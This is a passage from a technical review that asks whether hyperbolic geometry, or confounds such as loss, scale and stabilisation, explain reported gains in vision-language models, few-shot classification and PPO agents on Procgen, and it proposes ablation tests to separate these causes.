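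Training can also supply the hierarchy explicitly. In *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, Erdelez, Mettes and Bozorgtabar (2026) kept HyCoCLIP's encoders fixed and learned text prompts for classes and their parent categories. Across 11 datasets, adding the taxonomy raised the combined score for familiar and new classes by 0.9 to 2.0 points, depending on the prompt method. Parent categories also ended up nearer the origin than their classes, but this order is not evidence that the model learned a hierarchy through its geometry, because the method supplies the parents and trains with a cone loss.

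### AURORA and the difference in depth

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models*, argue that the distance loss works against the hierarchy. Lorentz distance depends on both radius and direction, so a caption and its image that lie in the same direction are still some distance apart unless their radii match. Pulling a matched pair together therefore shrinks the difference in radius that is supposed to show which item is more general.

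The argument also applies to flat space, where the distance between two vectors in the same direction is the difference in their lengths. The effect is not always complete. The published HyCoCLIP models were trained with the distance loss, but their average u still differs between captions (about 0.12) and images (about 0.20).

AURORA, the model that Luo and colleagues propose, compares captions and images only by angle. It uses radius for a new kind of cone, in which q descends from p if

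b − a ≥ θ/β,

where a and b are the radii of p and q, each multiplied by √c, θ is the angle between their directions, and β is a constant. A larger difference in direction requires a larger difference in depth. These cones nest because differences in depth add up along a chain of descendants, while the angle between its ends is at most the sum of the angles along the way. AURORA also trains on mismatched pairs, so that "apple" does not count as an ancestor of a rocket photograph.

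Luo and colleagues trained a small AURORA model on 10.3 million image–caption pairs with 17.8 million box labels. It scored highest on 13 of 16 classification tests. Its ImageNet accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 37.6% for ARGENT, the best earlier model. On COCO, the share of text searches that returned the right image in the top five results rose from 52.7% to 55.8%, and the tree error fell from 3.91 to 3.62.

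Their ablations allow us to follow most of the change step by step. Every row includes the same penalty on vector length:

| Comparison | Loss | Cone | ImageNet | Tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorentz distance | Softmax | Conventional | 36.1% | 3.94 |
| Lorentz distance | Sigmoid | Conventional | 37.3% | 3.85 |
| Angle | Sigmoid | Conventional | 38.1% | 3.79 |
| Angle | Sigmoid | None | 40.3% | 3.74 |
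| Angle | Sigmoid | AURORA's | 41.5% | 3.62 |

Switching from distance to angle, the change at issue, added 0.8 points on ImageNet. Removing the conventional cone added 2.2, more than any other step. The new cone and the sigmoid loss, which is computed separately for each pair, added about 1.3 each.

None of this gain requires curvature. AURORA's comparison and cone use only directions and radii, which a program can compute from the flat vectors without applying the exponential map. The penalty on vector length also depends only on the flat length and c. AURORA therefore supports separating direction from length more than it supports using hyperbolic space.

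### Few-shot image classification

In few-shot classification, a model must recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. A prototypical network averages the vectors of each class's examples to get a prototype, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Alvarado quotes a comparison on MiniImageNet with five classes and one example per class. The flat network scored 49.4% and the hyperbolic one 54.4%, with encoders from the same family.

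With one example per class, the prototype is that example's vector, so the averaging method cannot affect the result at test time. The gain must come from the distance, the encoder's training or the evaluation. The published 95% intervals are ±0.78 for the flat score and ±0.20 for the hyperbolic score. If test rounds varied equally, the hyperbolic score used about 15 times as many rounds. The two results therefore probably came from separate evaluations, and the networks may have received different amounts of tuning.

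A hyperbolic layer changes the scale of the scores as well as the geometry, so scale rather than curvature could explain an improvement in training. Suppose a flat classifier with five classes uses vectors of length 1 and applies a softmax to negative squared distances. The squared distances range from 0 to 4, so even if an image coincides with the right prototype and lies opposite the other four, the right class gets a probability of only 93%. Making every vector three times as long raises this above 99.99%. The nearest prototype stays the same, but easy examples now produce almost no gradient, so training concentrates on hard ones.

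A link between radius and uncertainty is not specific to hyperbolic geometry, because vector length can also act as a measure of confidence in flat space. In a flat classifier, an image vector near the origin has similar scores for all prototypes of equal length, and moving it outwards makes the scores differ more.

A better control would be a flat prototypical network with a learned temperature and the same limit on vector length, trained and tested on the same rounds. Alvarado recommends freezing the encoder and matching the scale of its features when comparing classifiers. Varying the number of examples per class would then show whether the hyperbolic average adds anything.

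### Reinforcement learning on Procgen

In reinforcement learning, an agent's possible futures branch with each action, so they resemble a tree, though imperfectly, because different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. Procgen is a set of games whose levels are generated by a program, so researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others.

Alvarado quotes results from Cetin and colleagues for PPO, a standard training method that tries to keep each update to the agent's behaviour small. Return is the total reward per game:

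| Game | Flat PPO | Hyperbolic PPO with stabilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 1.46 | 16.57 |
| Caveflyer | 5.86 | 5.20 |

The return on Bigfish rose more than elevenfold, while the return on Caveflyer fell by 11%. Averaging the two would show a large gain and hide the loss. Anyone claiming a general advantage for branching futures would also have to explain why only one of the two games benefited.

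The hyperbolic agent differs from the flat one in both geometry and stabilisation. It uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input, and rescales the features before mapping them into hyperbolic space. This comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

Hyperbolic agents need such measures because the exponential map magnifies changes in direction by a factor of sinh(√c·r)/(√c·r). This factor is 1.2 at √c·r = 1, 3.3 at √c·r = 3 and 186 at √c·r = 8. As features grow, a small change in the weights can therefore change behaviour much more than PPO is designed to allow.

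A later agent, Hyper++, limits the size of its features, changes the loss for predicting future reward and revises the hyperbolic layers. According to Alvarado, these changes made training more stable and about 30% faster than for earlier hyperbolic PPO agents. To test whether the geometry contributes to these gains, Hyper++ should be compared with a flat agent that uses the same loss and feature limits. Recording feature sizes and how much each update changes the agents' behaviour would also help show when the two begin to differ.

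### Three tests that separate the causes

The quickest test is to remove one operation from a trained model and keep all its weights. In an attention layer, one can apply the logarithmic map to the queries and keys, then replace the Lorentz distance with the Euclidean distance between the mapped vectors. This preserves each point's direction and distance from the origin, but the temperature needs refitting afterwards. Alvarado recommends comparing the raw scores as well as the accuracy, because the scores can change without changing the model's answers.

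The image–text results do not predict how this test would turn out for attention. The image–text vectors had u of at most 0.37, while the lift puts a typical 64-dimensional query at u = 8 when c = 1, far into the curved region, so removing the curvature could make a large difference. But a drop in performance would show only that the trained weights depend on the operation, since a flat model might learn other weights that work equally well.

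The next test is therefore to retrain the model in flat space with the same loss, as Byrman and colleagues did. Each model needs several seeds and its own tuning, and both need the same learned scales. If the flat model does worse even though removing the curvature from the trained hyperbolic model had no effect, the curvature probably helped during training. A further run could use hyperbolic distance for the first tenth of training and Euclidean distance afterwards.

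The third test removes the hierarchy from the data while preserving simpler properties. For a supplied taxonomy, one can assign classes to random parents while keeping each group the same size. For recommendation, one can rewire the graph as described in the previous section. For control, Alvarado suggests keeping the number of actions fixed while varying how often different action sequences reach the same state. If a hyperbolic agent keeps its advantage when most paths merge, branching is unlikely to be the reason for it.

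The table gives the most likely reading of each combination of results for a hyperbolic model that beat its original baseline:

| Removing the curvature from the trained model | Retraining in flat space | Destroying the hierarchy | Most likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Matches | – | The loss, labels or tuning |
| No effect | Does worse | – | Curvature early in training |
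| Hurts | Matches | – | Something a flat model can learn too |
| Hurts | Does worse | Gain disappears | Geometry that represents the hierarchy |
| Hurts | Does worse | Gain remains | Another property of the score, or stability |

To separate the two explanations in the last row, researchers can give the flat model a score that grows as slowly as the Lorentz distance, such as the arsinh score from the section on controlled comparisons. A study should also report stability separately, including how many runs failed and how much the successful ones varied. If the hyperbolic model has a higher average mainly because fewer of its runs failed, a lower learning rate or a limit on vector length might give the flat model the same benefit.
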